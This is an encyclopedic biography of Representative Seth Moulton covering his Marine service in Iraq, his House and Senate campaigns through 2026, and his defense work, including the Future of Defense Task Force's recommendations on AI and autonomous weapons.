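# Seth Moulton: military service, congressional career and work on defense technology

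## Education, four tours in Iraq and work before politics

Seth Moulton is an American politician and former Marine Corps officer. A Democrat, he has represented Massachusetts's 6th congressional district, which includes many of Boston's northern suburbs, since January 2015. In 2026 he ran for the Senate instead of seeking a seventh House term, and lost to the incumbent, Ed Markey, on September 1. He will leave Congress in January 2027, and Dan Koh, also a Democrat, will take over the seat.

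Moulton first reached the House of Representatives, the larger chamber of the US Congress, by winning a primary, in which a party's voters choose its candidate for the general election. All House members face election every two years. Much of his legislative work has gone through the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the US military and drafts the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The NDAA sets defense policy and authorizes spending but does not provide the money. One subject he has taken up in Congress is autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person.

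### From Marblehead to Quantico

Moulton grew up in Marblehead, a coastal town in the district he later represented, and graduated in 1997 from Phillips Academy, a boarding school in nearby Andover. His parents had protested against the Vietnam War and forbade their children to play with toy guns, according to *Who is Seth Moulton?*, a candidate profile from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Jacobson, 2019).

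Moulton studied physics at Harvard, rowed for two years and practiced the organ in Memorial Church. He met Peter Gomes, the church's minister, through the organ, and Gomes became his mentor. In Harvard Magazine's *Seth Moulton, Harvard graduate and former Marine, is profiled* (2014), Moulton recalled Gomes arguing that it is not enough to believe in service or support the people who serve, and that you ought to serve yourself. Gomes said in *Moulton '01 Works to Build Iraq's Free Press*, a 2004 article in the student newspaper, that he had never explicitly advised Moulton to join the military.

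Moulton also considered the Peace Corps and teaching overseas. In CommonWealth Beacon's *Not your typical congressman*, an interview from late 2014, he said he chose the Marines because he respected the 18- and 19-year-olds who were already risking their lives and thought people with his advantages should do their part too. He pointed to the walls of Memorial Church, which list far more Harvard men killed in the Second World War than in Vietnam.

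He made the same case publicly at his graduation in June 2001, in the Undergraduate English Oration, a student speech at Harvard's commencement. The speech centered on Dexter Gate, an entrance to Harvard Yard. He told his classmates that students enter under an inscription about growing in wisdom, but few notice the one on the way out: "Depart to serve better thy country and thy kind." His grandparents' generation had fought the Second World War, and his parents' generation had served in the Vietnam War or protested it. "Where is our fight?" he asked, as quoted in New England Public Media's *Ambition Served Moulton Well In Combat, But Not Always In Politics* (2019).

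Moulton had already decided to join the Marines three months before the September 11 attacks. The fall class for officer candidates was full, so his training began in January 2002. In 2003, however, his mother told The Harvard Crimson that he had put off training partly to avoid the summer heat and partly to win over his parents, since the news had "crushed" her. The delay probably explains why some biographies say he joined in 2001 and others say 2002. He completed Officer Candidates School at Quantico, Virginia, and became a second lieutenant. The Marine Corps then sent him to the First Marine Division in California.

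### Four tours in Iraq

Moulton's first job was infantry platoon commander. A Marine infantry platoon has roughly 40 people, most of them in their teens or early twenties, in squads led by sergeants and corporals. The commander trains them, plans how to carry out orders, directs the squads in combat, calls for mortars, artillery or aircraft, and is responsible for the outcome. He is usually a lieutenant with less experience than his sergeants. Alex Lemons, a noncommissioned officer who served under Moulton in 2003, told New England Public Media that Moulton stood out for recognizing his own inexperience and listening to the senior enlisted men.

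Moulton sailed for the Gulf in January 2003. In Kuwait the lieutenants took bets on whether President George W. Bush would order an invasion, and Moulton bet against it. At 3 a.m. on March 20 his commander called him into a tent, told him the war had begun, and introduced two new members of his platoon, both 17 and just out of training. Moulton told this story in an interview with the Boston public broadcaster GBH, *20 years after the US invaded Iraq, Rep. Seth Moulton reflects* (2023).

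Within days the platoon was fighting in Nasiriyah, in southern Iraq, in the first major battle of the invasion. Moulton led an assault that cleared an enemy stronghold. When American artillery fire critically wounded one of his Marines, he ran to the man and arranged medical help, although more rounds might have landed there. For this he received the Navy and Marine Corps Commendation Medal for valor. Jim Mattis, later secretary of defense, approved the citation. The Washington Examiner's *'Fearlessly exposed himself to enemy fire'* quotes it and the citation for Moulton's second medal.

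Moulton said his unit was the first company of Marines to enter Baghdad. The men wore chemical suits the whole way because they expected a gas attack. He wrote to The Harvard Crimson that after the fighting they met cheering crowds so large that they blocked the patrols.

The Marines then moved south to Hillah, where Moulton, at 24, ended up in charge of a newspaper and of television and radio stations. He and his interpreter, Mohammed Harba, also created *Moulton and Mohammed*, a television show for Iraqis and American troops in which the two discussed conditions in the region after the invasion. It ran for about three months, until his unit left. He was home by September.

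The second tour was much bloodier. In August 2004 his battalion fought the militia of the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr in the city of Najaf, partly in a cemetery. The 11th Marine Expeditionary Unit (2005), the larger force to which the battalion belonged, described the battle as a three-week assault. Nick Henry, a lance corporal in the platoon, told New England Public Media that militiamen would emerge from tunnels in front of the Marines and then behind them, so the platoon had to turn back and clear the same ground again. Half the men had never been in combat. Henry rated Moulton among the better platoon commanders of his five combat deployments, but said he sometimes tried tactics too advanced for entry-level Marines. Henry and Lemons were both friendly to Moulton and spoke while he was running for president, but Henry's criticism makes his praise easier to believe.

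Moulton received the Bronze Star for his actions in Najaf. After the militia attacked Iraqi security forces at the city's main police station, he and his platoon held the position for six hours under mortar, rocket, sniper and machine-gun fire. He exposed himself to that fire to direct the destruction of a mortar that had wounded three of his men. The platoon repeatedly assaulted enemy fighters who were rolling grenades down a staircase and firing blindly at anyone who tried to climb it. The temperature reached 135 degrees Fahrenheit, and Moulton slept less than two hours in two days.

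In 2005, for his third tour, he left the infantry platoon to join General David Petraeus's staff as a special assistant. He then left the Marines. In 2007 Petraeus, who by then commanded all US forces in Iraq, asked him to come back for the "surge", in which the US sent extra troops to regain control of the country. Moulton agreed, and persuaded Lemons to re-enlist too. They and a third Marine, Captain Ann Gildroy Fox, traveled around Iraq looking for Iraqi forces willing to fight the insurgents and resist Iranian infiltration.

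In 2008, at Petraeus's request, Moulton worked as a liaison to tribal leaders in southern Iraq. His three-person team lived under constant attack in Diwaniyah, in a building without running water. Fox credits Moulton's grit for the team's success in securing the region, though a team that small can only have been one part of the effort. Petraeus told Harvard Magazine that Moulton's initiative, courage and capacity for work were "all off the charts". Moulton left the Corps in 2008 as a captain.

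The Washington Examiner quotes the citations for two of Moulton's medals, a Bronze Star for Najaf and a Commendation Medal for Nasiriyah. Vote Smart, which compiles biographies of American politicians, also lists a single Bronze Star. Some biographical listings credit him with two, perhaps because they count both of his valor awards as Bronze Stars. The military also gives the Bronze Star for meritorious service, but the "V" on his marks an act of heroism in combat, as Loredo (2004) explained for the Marine Corps in *Combat Center Marine receives Bronze Star for actions in Iraq*.

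Moulton kept both awards to himself for a decade. Voters and his parents learned of them in October 2014, a few weeks before his first general election, from The Boston Globe's *Seth Moulton underplays military service* (2014). The newspaper had obtained his military record and begun asking questions, according to Boston.com's *Mass. Congressional Hopeful Seth Moulton Kept His Military Awards a Secret* (2014). Moulton explained his silence by saying that front-line veterans have "a healthy disrespect" for people who go around telling war stories.

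### A critic of the war he fought in

Moulton says that he opposed the Iraq War, a claim his opponent's campaign questioned in 2014. It is unclear when he came to that view. The letter and email that The Harvard Crimson quoted in 2003 contain no criticism of the invasion. He called his task "an important job" and asked his brother to support the troops whatever he thought of US foreign policy. These messages are weak evidence of Moulton's views on the war, because a serving lieutenant had good reason to keep his politics out of a newspaper.

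Moulton criticized the US government's handling of the occupation of Iraq in *No End in Sight*, Charles Ferguson's 2007 Academy Award-nominated documentary on the subject. He was one of three Iraq veterans whom Ferguson chose to include. At the end of the film he asks, "Is this the best that America can do?", as quoted in *Congress, Heal Thyself*, a paper from Georgetown's Institute for the Study of Diplomacy.

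Moulton opposed the war, but in the GBH interview he said the invasion itself went well, though he called the decision to invade flawed. He remembered Iraqis as thrilled to be rid of their dictator. He said the failure came afterward, when the U.S. government put too few resources and too little thought into rebuilding the country. He considers the surge a success and, unlike critics who wanted the troops out as soon as possible, thinks American forces withdrew too quickly under President Barack Obama. Yet he opposed sending troops back in 2014.

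He has criticized Congress most harshly. In the CommonWealth Beacon interview, he called the war largely "a mistake of Washington", made by legislators who did not understand what they were starting and then failed to support the people they had sent.

Moulton usually explains his four tours by saying that he did not want anyone to go in his place. He was already giving this reason in early 2004, ten years before he first ran for office, when he told an audience at Memorial Church that service meant "not letting someone else go in your place", as Hemel reported. He could also affect how his own part of the war went, whatever he thought of the war as a whole. The best evidence that he meant what he said about service is his fourth tour, for which he volunteered after he had left the Marines and criticized the occupation on camera.

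Moulton traces his political career to his service in Iraq. He says that after a bad day in Najaf in 2004, a young Marine in his platoon told him he should run for Congress someday so that this would not happen again. He had no plan to run at the time and did other things for several years after the war.

### Business school, a railway and a start-up

In 2008 Moulton went back to Harvard for a three-year joint program at its business and public policy schools, and he finished in 2011 with a master's degree from each. The G.I. Bill, the federal education benefit for veterans, helped pay for it. While there he worked on Alan Khazei's 2009 campaign for the US Senate and spent a summer at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. After the January 2010 earthquake he went to Haiti with a team of doctors and veterans. He told Harvard Magazine that he knew how to put together a plan, though he wasn't a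 doctor. The team helped set up electronic medical records for the relief effort.

Moulton's first job after graduating, which he held for about a year, was managing director of Texas Central Railway, a company that wanted to link Dallas and Houston by high-speed train. His congressional office has described this work as "building America's first high-speed rail line", but the company was still planning the line and laid no track while he was there. The job left him with a lasting interest in rail, which he pursued in Congress. While he was in Texas, Emily Cherniack, who recruits veterans and others with a record of service to run for office, called to suggest he run for the House, but he at first said no.

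Moulton's other venture was Eastern Healthcare Partners, a start-up working on obesity that he founded with Sam Bakri, a doctor. A Boston Globe photo caption dates the founding to January 1, 2011, while Jacobson lists Moulton as the company's president in 2012 and 2013. The company raised money from investors and drafted a partnership agreement with the Johns Hopkins School of Medicine. When Moulton announced his run for Congress in July 2013, The Daily Item (2013), a newspaper in Lynn, Massachusetts, described him as its president and co-founder.

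In October 2014, the Boston Globe reported that Eastern Healthcare Partners had no revenue, was still "incubating", and had closed its only Massachusetts office. In 2019, as Moulton weighed a run for president, the Globe published another article about the company, *The failed weight-loss company behind Seth Moulton's time as a 'successful' entrepreneur*.

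## Elections from the 2014 upset to the 2026 Senate defeat

### The 2014 upset

Moulton at first declined to run for the House, but by the summer of 2012 he was considering running as an independent against John Tierney, the Democrat who had held the 6th district since 1997. He decided against it in July, saying that building a campaign, finding volunteers and raising the money was "just too much to accomplish in three months". He also told the newspaper Roll Call that his own polling had shown "a clear path to victory" and that he might run for office later.

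That November Tierney beat the Republican Richard Tisei by only about one percentage point, after a tax case involving his wife's family. In July 2013 Moulton announced that he would run against Tierney in the Democratic primary. He argued that Tierney had accomplished too little in nine terms. Tisei was running again, which also gave Democrats a practical reason to consider someone new.

Tierney's campaign questioned whether Moulton was much of a Democrat. Its advertisements cited a donation he had received from a New Hampshire political action committee (a group that raises money for candidates) that had previously given only to Republicans. Moulton said he had returned the money, and federal filings confirmed that he did so in February 2014. He denied being more conservative than Tierney.

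The Iraq War was a harder subject for Moulton. Tierney had voted in 2002 against authorizing the invasion, and one of his aides said Moulton had "changed his mind" about the war. But Moulton was endorsed by Stanley McChrystal, the retired general who had commanded US forces in Afghanistan and had never made a political endorsement before.

Moulton won the primary by 50.8% to 40.1%. Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed him for the general election against Tisei. Tisei criticized him for pulling out of a radio debate in October to attend fundraisers in New York, but Moulton won by 55.0% to 41.1%.

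He never had a close House race again. He ran unopposed in 2016 and 2024, and won 65.2% of the vote in 2018, 65.4% in 2020 and 62.9% in 2022. During the 2022 race he refused to debate his Republican opponent, Bob May, because May would not accept that Joe Biden had won the 2020 presidential election.

### Serve America and the attempt to replace Pelosi

With a safe seat, Moulton could spend time on other people's campaigns. In 2017 he founded Serve America, a political action committee that backs candidates who have done military or other national service. It gave them money and put them in touch with one another. Abigail Spanberger, a former CIA officer who won a Virginia House seat in 2018, credited Moulton with creating a network of candidates who could support each other and compare notes.

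Serve America raised more than $7.5 million for the candidates it endorsed in the 2018 midterms. According to the campaign-finance group Issue One, only two Democrats' committees raised more, those of House leader Steny Hoyer and Senator Kamala Harris. Serve America publicly backed 34 Democrats for Congress, and 18 of them won, including 15 who took seats from Republicans. Democrats gained about 40 House seats and the majority that year, so some of the 18 would probably have won without Moulton's help. Still, Moulton had built an unusually large operation by his second term. In 2020 Serve America's winners included Mark Kelly, a new senator from Arizona, and Jake Auchincloss, a new House member from Massachusetts.

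Moulton then tried to stop Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, from becoming speaker again. He called for "a new generation of leadership", a phrase he has used ever since. After winning the party's nomination, Pelosi would still need a majority in a vote of the whole House in January, so about twenty Democratic defectors could have blocked her. Moulton said he was "100 percent confident" that she did not have the votes.

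But he had no candidate to replace her. His first choice, Karen Bass of California, turned him down and supported Pelosi. On November 28, 2018, House Democrats nominated Pelosi by 203 votes to 32. That many opponents could still have denied her the speakership in January, but in December she agreed to limit her time in the job, and most of them dropped their opposition. Moulton eventually voted for her.

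Moulton lost some goodwill at home over the episode. In 2020 he faced his first primary challengers since taking office, Angus McQuilken and Jamie Belsito, but beat them with 78% of the vote.

### The presidential campaign of 2019

Moulton entered the race for the Democratic presidential nomination on April 22, 2019, after visiting Iowa and New Hampshire, the first two states to vote. About twenty Democrats were running. James Garfield, in 1880, is the only sitting House member to have won the presidency.

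Moulton centered his presidential campaign on national security. He thought Democrats should challenge President Donald Trump on his record as commander in chief, and he presented himself as the veteran who could do it. He wanted to strengthen NATO and to keep some troops in Afghanistan temporarily to fight terrorism. He attacked Biden, the front-runner, for voting in 2002 to authorize the Iraq War. He also wanted to reopen talks on a Pacific trade agreement that Trump had abandoned, and to use tariffs only as part of a wider strategy with allies.

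On domestic policy, he had sponsored a bill to raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour over five years, and he supported nuclear power and legal marijuana. He placed himself to the right of the two leading progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Warren. He said Sanders wanted to turn the United States into a socialist country, and he objected to Warren's plan to break up the largest technology companies.

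In May, he disclosed that he had lived with post-traumatic stress since Iraq and had sought treatment. At the same time, he released a mental health plan that called for regular checkups for service members and veterans, yearly screenings for high school students, and a short national number to call in a crisis. He also pursued the crisis number in Congress.

The disclosure brought him attention but not enough support to reach the debates. For the first two, in June and July, the Democratic National Committee required candidates either to reach 1% in three approved polls or to collect donations from 65,000 people, including at least 200 in each of 20 states. Moulton met neither requirement, and because he had started late and was little known, missing the debates left him few ways to catch up. The September debate had stricter requirements, with candidates needing both 2% in four polls and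 130,000 donors.

Moulton never rose above 2% in any poll. In early August, a Suffolk University and Boston Globe poll of 500 voters in New Hampshire, which borders his district, found no Moulton supporters. On August 7 he laid off about half of his 30 staff. The campaign had raised about $1 million, far less than Serve America had raised for other candidates the year before.

Moulton withdrew on August 23, four months after entering the race. He said the contest had narrowed to Biden, Warren and Sanders. Trump joked on Twitter that the stock market had fallen 573 points on the news that "Seth Moulton, whoever that may be" was out. Moulton later campaigned for Biden in Iowa and New Hampshire. His aides had hoped that a Democratic president would make him secretary of defense or of veterans affairs, or ambassador to the United Nations, but Biden did not offer him a post.

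### The Senate primary of 2026

Moulton made the generational argument again in 2024, this time against Biden. On July 4 he became the third House Democrat to call on the president to end his reelection campaign. Two weeks later, he wrote in The Boston Globe that Biden had not seemed to recognize him at a D-Day anniversary in Normandy.

After Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the nominee, lost to Trump in November, Moulton told The New York Times that Democrats spent too much effort trying not to offend anyone. Giving transgender athletes as an example, he said he did not want his two young daughters knocked down in a game by "a male or formerly male athlete", but "as a Democrat I'm supposed to ...". His campaign manager resigned. Governor Maura Healey condemned the remarks, hundreds of people protested outside his Salem office, and the city's Democratic committee promised to find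 someone to run against him.

On October 15, 2025, Moulton announced that he would challenge Senator Ed Markey instead of seeking re-election to the House. Markey was 79 and had served in Congress since 1976. Moulton called Markey a "good man" but said he should not be seeking another six-year term at 80, according to *Congressman Moulton launches primary challenge against Sen. Markey, calling for generational change*, a report by the Boston public radio station WBUR. Moulton said the Democratic Party had clung to the status quo and was not fighting Trump hard enough. He later promised that his first vote in the Senate would be to replace Chuck Schumer as Democratic leader.

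Two political scientists thought Moulton had a chance against Markey. Erin O'Brien of UMass Boston told GBH that Biden's exit had made age a bigger liability for Democrats than it was in 2020, when Markey beat another younger challenger, Representative Joe Kennedy III, 55% to 45%. Ray La Raja of UMass Amherst doubted Markey could count on young voters again in a midterm year.

Markey answered that what matters is "the age of your ideas". He campaigned on his record, including the Green New Deal climate program, which he had sponsored with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and a fund for climate projects that became part of a 2022 law. He called for Medicare for All, which would put everyone on government health insurance. Moulton wanted universal health care but opposed that plan. Markey also promised that this would be his last term. In *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger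 Challenger in Democratic Primary*, Lee (2026) quoted him as saying, "There's only one progressive in this race".

That line worked partly because Moulton had not built his case on policy. He said disagreement with Markey on the issues was not his reason for running, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Markey defeats Moulton in US Senate primary* (2026). The two agreed on a good deal, including abolishing Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal deportation agency. If voters saw little difference in policy, age was the main reason to switch, but Markey gave them differences to consider. Moulton added one himself in November 2025, when he joined 85 other House Democrats in voting for a Republican resolution "denouncing the horrors of socialism".

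The race became bitter in August. In the second of three debates, on August 3, Moulton asked why Markey had met a lobbyist working for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The lobbyist had written in a 2015 email that he had briefed Markey about a prisoner in Senegal, but nothing in the public files shows that Markey knew Epstein was involved. Markey called the question "the worst kind of character assassination" and noted afterward that the same lobbyist had given Moulton $2,000.

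Markey in turn accused Moulton of making money from defense companies with business before his own committee. Moulton's investments in three companies, Divergent, Oura and WebAI, had grown to at least $1 million. He had said in June that he would not vote on anything that might benefit them.

Moulton also attacked Markey for voting to authorize the Iraq War. The issue favored Moulton, as it had against Biden in 2019. In 2014, however, it had been Tierney's best argument against Moulton, because Tierney had voted no. Moulton's campaign also made an ad out of Markey's halting answer about whether he used AI.

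### The dispute over transgender athletes

Markey repeatedly brought up Moulton's 2024 remarks. Moulton's tone had changed more than his position. He had cosponsored a Transgender Bill of Rights before the controversy, and in January 2025 he voted against a national ban on transgender girls in girls' sports, which he called "too extreme". That same month he told WBUR, "The backlash proved my point", meaning that Democrats could not even debate the subject.

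He sounded more conciliatory once he was running for the Senate. In November 2025 he said he had listened to people who "were hurt by" the way he framed his comments, and promised to lead on transgender rights legislation. At the August 3 debate he told transgender people he was sorry if his comments had hurt them. Markey replied that Moulton had thrown transgender children "under the political bus" by blaming the party's defeat on its defense of them.

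Lee reported that just before the primary, Moulton told Politico he had never meant to hurt anyone, but that "I absolutely do not apologize for starting a debate". The position was coherent, but it gave neither side much. Voters offended by his remarks got an apology for the hurt but not for the argument, and those who had liked his bluntness heard him soften it.

### The result and the explanations for it

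Moulton's first and best poll, a survey for the Fiscal Alliance Foundation before he announced his candidacy, had him leading Markey by 43% to 21% among likely voters but by only 38% to 30% among Democrats, GBH reported. That result was an outlier, and later that October a UMass Amherst and YouGov poll put Markey ahead by 51% to 28%. At the party convention on May 30, Markey won 72.9% of the delegates' votes.

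The race tightened for a while. In June, a University of New Hampshire poll found Markey leading by only 41% to 35%, with 23% undecided. By late August, the same pollster had his lead at 63% to 28%.

On September 1 Markey won by 64.7% to 35.0%, or about 581,000 votes to 314,000. Moulton's share matched the June poll, while Markey's was 24 points higher. Most undecided voters appear to have gone to Markey once they started paying attention, though the June sample was small. Moulton told supporters he was confident others would "buck the system when they're told to wait their turn", according to Roll Call's *Markey coasts to victory over Moulton in Massachusetts primary* (2026).

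Most commentators attributed the defeat to ideology. *Markey rolls to victory* (Smith and Wolman, 2026), in CommonWealth Beacon, said that voters found Markey to be "the unalloyed progressive". *Ed Markey's big primary win shows Democrats choose leftism over youth* (Antle, 2026) made a similar case in the conservative Washington Examiner. In the left-wing New Republic, *Good Riddance, Seth Moulton* (Bacon, 2026) similarly argued that Moulton had tried to distance himself from the party's base and that this no longer works.

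Other results from 2026 fit this explanation. Roll Call reported that seven House Democrats had already lost primaries that year, mostly to younger challengers on their left. On the day Moulton lost, two other veteran Massachusetts Democrats, Richard Neal and Stephen Lynch, each held off a 39-year-old challenger. Neal's opponent ran to his left, and Lynch's criticized his moderate votes. The challengers took about 46% and 43%, well above Moulton's 35%. The comparison is rough because the electorates differed, but it suggests that youth was not enough for a challenger who ran to the incumbent's right.

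*Seth Moulton's anti-trans shape-shifting ends in a humiliating blowout in Massachusetts* (2026), published in the LGBTQ news magazine The Advocate, tied the loss specifically to his remarks about transgender people. Its headline is harsher than his voting record supports. The remarks surely hurt him, but they were also Markey's best evidence that Moulton was too moderate for the state, so their effect is hard to separate from that of his politics in general.

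Markey was also a strong incumbent. Warren, who had endorsed Moulton in 2014, backed Markey this time, as did Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and most of the state's House members. Most of the officeholders who supported Moulton were from other states, and several were fellow veterans, such as Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey. Money mattered less, because although Markey had raised $8.1 million by mid-August, Moulton had raised $6.2 million, enough to reach voters. Some voters did not mind Markey's age. Newsday's *Sen. Ed Markey, 80, wins Mass. Democratic primary over opponent* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Antoine Hilaire, a 76-year-old who voted for Markey in Brockton, as saying the senator was "doing a good job".

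Markey beat the Republican John Deaton in November by 63.7% to 31.7%. Dan Koh, a former Biden administration official, won Moulton's House seat the same day, defeating the Republican Micah Quinney Jones. John Tierney had endorsed Koh.

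## Work on the House Armed Services Committee

### How a committee member shapes defense policy

Moulton has served on the House Armed Services Committee since he entered Congress in January 2015. The House has left military funding to its Appropriations Committee since 1920, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2018), so Armed Services members work mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so a proposal included in it has a much better chance of becoming law than a standalone bill.

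Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, subcommittees question officials about it at hearings, and the committee then meets to debate and amend its draft of the bill. In June 2026 members spent 14 hours on the $1.15 trillion bill for fiscal 2027 before advancing it, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). The whole House can amend the bill again before voting on it, and negotiators from both chambers then settle the differences between the House and Senate versions. House leaders chose Moulton as one of those negotiators for the fiscal 2020 bill, as the House Armed Services Committee's *Defense Bill Goes to Conference and House Leadership Announces Conferees* shows.

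Members gain influence by leading one of the seven subcommittees. Each has a chair from the majority party and a ranking member, who leads the minority party's members. Moulton was the ranking member of Oversight and Investigations in the 2017–18 Congress, according to Military Wiki's *House Armed Services Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations*. That subcommittee could investigate almost anything the military did if the full committee's chairman agreed, but it could not write legislation.

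Moulton became ranking member of the Strategic Forces subcommittee in 2023 and kept the post in 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *House Armed Services Leaders Make Subcommittee Assignments*. The subcommittee writes part of the NDAA and handles nuclear weapons, missile defense, space and arms control. Its remit includes the Pentagon's missiles and the Energy Department's work on warheads, but bombers belong to the Seapower subcommittee. AI belongs to the subcommittee on cyber and innovative technologies, under the rules in the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2022).

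On March 28, 2023, the Strategic Forces subcommittee held a hearing on the fiscal 2024 budget for nuclear forces, with Moulton as its ranking member, or senior Democrat. Members use such hearings to question officials on the record about a program's cost and purpose a few months before voting on it, and a ranking member can use the answers to argue for changes. Republicans held the majority, so Moulton needed some of their votes to make any changes.

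### The Future of Defense Task Force

Moulton's biggest project on the committee was the Future of Defense Task Force. Adam Smith, the committee's Democratic chairman, and Mac Thornberry, its senior Republican, set it up in October 2019, two months after Moulton dropped out of the presidential race. Its job was to examine whether the Pentagon was ready for long-range threats and new global competitors. It had three months, with the option of three more (House Armed Services Committee, 2019).

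Moulton led the Task Force with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The other Democrats were Susan Davis, Chrissy Houlahan and Elissa Slotkin, and the other Republicans were Scott DesJarlais, Paul Mitchell and Michael Waltz. In the Washington Examiner's *‘We’ve both been downrange’* (2019), Banks said that he and Moulton brought a fresh perspective because both had deployed since September 11.

The Task Force held two public hearings. At the first, on October 29, 2019, members heard from Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Talent, a former Republican senator. Moulton presided over the second, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Supercharging the Innovation Base* (2020). The three witnesses there all came from industry, including Chris Brose, who worked for Anduril, which sells the sort of autonomous systems the Task Force later recommended.

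Members also heard from 24 briefers, including the head of the Pentagon's AI center, intelligence officers, and researchers from the RAND Corporation, a policy institute that does much of its work for the military. They traveled to Southeast Asia, East Africa, Silicon Valley, and security conferences in Halifax and Munich. They had planned to report in about six months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *House Armed Services Committee Forms Task Force to Study Future Defense Needs*, but took almost a year. The report came out on September 29, 2020, and the co-chairs presented it the next day at a Brookings Institution event.

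The main finding of the Future of Defense Task Force (2020) was that China would be the most serious economic and military threat to the United States for the next 20 to 30 years. The task force considered Russia the more immediate danger because of its nuclear arsenal, but thought its weak economy would probably reduce its power over time. It did not blame a lack of U.S. defense spending, which was more than $730 billion in 2019, compared with roughly $260 billion for China and $65 billion for Russia.

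The members thought too much of that money went to "legacy" systems, the older weapons and equipment the military already owned. By their figures, these would still make up 70% of the force in 2030. China, meanwhile, was building missiles that could sink American aircraft carriers and cost a fraction as much, rather than trying to match the carriers one for one. Flournoy asked whether the Pentagon might do better to give up one carrier and buy many drones for the same money.

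The report also cited Brose's claim that over the previous decade the United States had lost almost every war game simulating a conflict with China. The result of a war game depends heavily on its assumptions, and Brose had a commercial interest in the conclusion. But the members also relied on a commission that Congress had set up to review defense strategy, which had found that the Pentagon lacked workable plans for fighting China or Russia.

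AI got the most attention, as Nextgov's *Congressional Report Spotlights AI, Emerging Technologies as Future of National Security* (2020) noted. The first of the 14 recommendations was to "undertake and win the artificial intelligence race", using the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, as the model. The Pentagon would have to consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before funding any major weapons program. New programs would also have to be ready to use AI and connect with the military's shared command networks.

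The second recommendation was a global treaty on civilian and military AI, modeled on the Geneva Conventions and the treaties covering chemical and nuclear weapons. Democracies would lead the drafting, but the aim was for every country to sign, especially those developing AI. Countries could amend the treaty as the technology changed. Moulton has continued to call for Geneva Conventions for AI.

The Task Force wanted the government to spend at least 1% of GDP on basic research and development, and the Pentagon to devote 3.4% of its budget to science and technology. It also proposed independent studies of which older weapons would still be useful over the next 50 years. A panel from Congress, the Pentagon and industry would then recommend which to retire, replace or rebuild. This was a cautious approach to the report's hardest subject, since the Task Force named no weapon to cancel and gave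 defense companies a seat on the panel.

### What became of the recommendations

In March 2022 Moulton and Banks published a scorecard that divided the 14 recommendations into 55 parts. They judged that 14 parts were fully or nearly complete, 34 were partly complete or under way, and 7 had made no progress or faced serious obstacles. Much of the action came through the NDAA for fiscal 2022, which President Biden had signed in December 2021. The table gives some of the main results reported by the Future of Defense Task Force (2022).

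| Recommendation | Position in March 2022 | Co-chairs' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Consider an AI or autonomous option before funding any major weapons program | Congress required a report on autonomy in major weapons | Starting |
| Make all new major programs ready for AI | No proposal in Congress to require it | None |
| Create a global AI treaty | No treaty, but UNESCO had adopted non-binding AI ethics principles | Starting |
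| Spend 3.4% of the defense budget on science and technology | 2.23%, up from 2.07% in fiscal 2020 | Partial |
| Study older weapons systems | Congress required a Pentagon review | Near full |
| Increase funding tenfold for the Defense Innovation Unit and similar offices | The unit's funding rose from $26.1 million to $31.8 million in a year | Partial |
| Start paid year-of-service programs for young people | No new programs proposed | None |

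The co-chairs graded their own work, sometimes generously. They gave full marks for "bolstering and expanding" a supply-chain task force because the government had extended it for six months. As evidence of progress toward an AI treaty, they cited European Union rules that were then only a proposal and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which had come out seven months before the Task Force's report.

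The scorecard also cannot show how much of this the Task Force caused. Other groups were pressing for many of the same things. One was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose work the members had drawn on. The clearest case for the Task Force's influence is the review of older weapons, which its members "successfully commissioned", according to *Moulton and Banks Release Future of Defense Task Force Implementation Report* (2022), from Seth Moulton's office. But the co-chairs admitted that the fight to retire old equipment was "just beginning".

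Other recommendations did become law in some form. The fiscal 2022 NDAA created a commission on biotechnology and another on how the Pentagon draws up its budget, and it required the Pentagon to appoint an officer to recruit people with digital skills. It also authorized $4.56 billion for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, about $1 billion more than in either of the two previous years. In February 2021, Biden extended New START, the nuclear arms treaty with Russia, for five years, as the Task Force and many others had recommended.

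National service made the least progress, which must have disappointed Moulton in particular. On AI, Congress had asked for a report but had not made the Pentagon change how it buys weapons.

### The flight to Kabul

The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, as the war in Afghanistan was ending. American forces held the airport while they evacuated Americans and Afghans who had worked with them. On August 24, Moulton and Peter Meijer, a Michigan Republican and Army veteran, flew to Kabul without telling House leaders or the administration.

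The two said they had kept the trip secret to minimize disruption and had gone to oversee the evacuation and offer guidance to the administration. Several officials said the visit had distracted people from the evacuation. Nancy Pelosi, the speaker, reminded all House members that the Defense and State Departments had asked them to stay away, because such trips would "unnecessarily divert needed resources". Moulton said, "I don't care what pundits in Washington are saying," and added that they had been wrong about the war for 20 years.

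That did not answer the complaint, which came from officials running the evacuation as well as from pundits. But the trip did change Moulton's mind about the August 31 deadline for leaving. He and Meijer had gone intending to press Biden to extend it, but came back saying the evacuation had started so late that an extension would not get everyone out. Two days after their visit, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at an airport gate.

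Moulton has since backed the Afghan Adjustment Act, which would let Afghans who helped the US military stay in the United States permanently. Congress has not passed it.

### The Brandon Act and the 988 crisis line

Moulton has had more success with mental health legislation. The Brandon Act is named after Brandon Caserta, a 21-year-old sailor who killed himself in 2018. It lets service members ask a commanding officer or senior supervisor for a mental health evaluation at any time and without giving a reason. The supervisor must then refer them as soon as practicable. The law is also meant to keep the request confidential, because many service members fear asking for help will damage their careers.

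Moulton introduced the bill in the House in 2021, and Mark Kelly, one of the senators Serve America had helped elect, took it up in the Senate. Congress included it in the fiscal 2022 NDAA, so it did not need a separate vote. The Defense Department did not order the services to carry out the law until 2023, as McCullough, Putterman and Sherman (2026) noted in a fact-check for PolitiFact.

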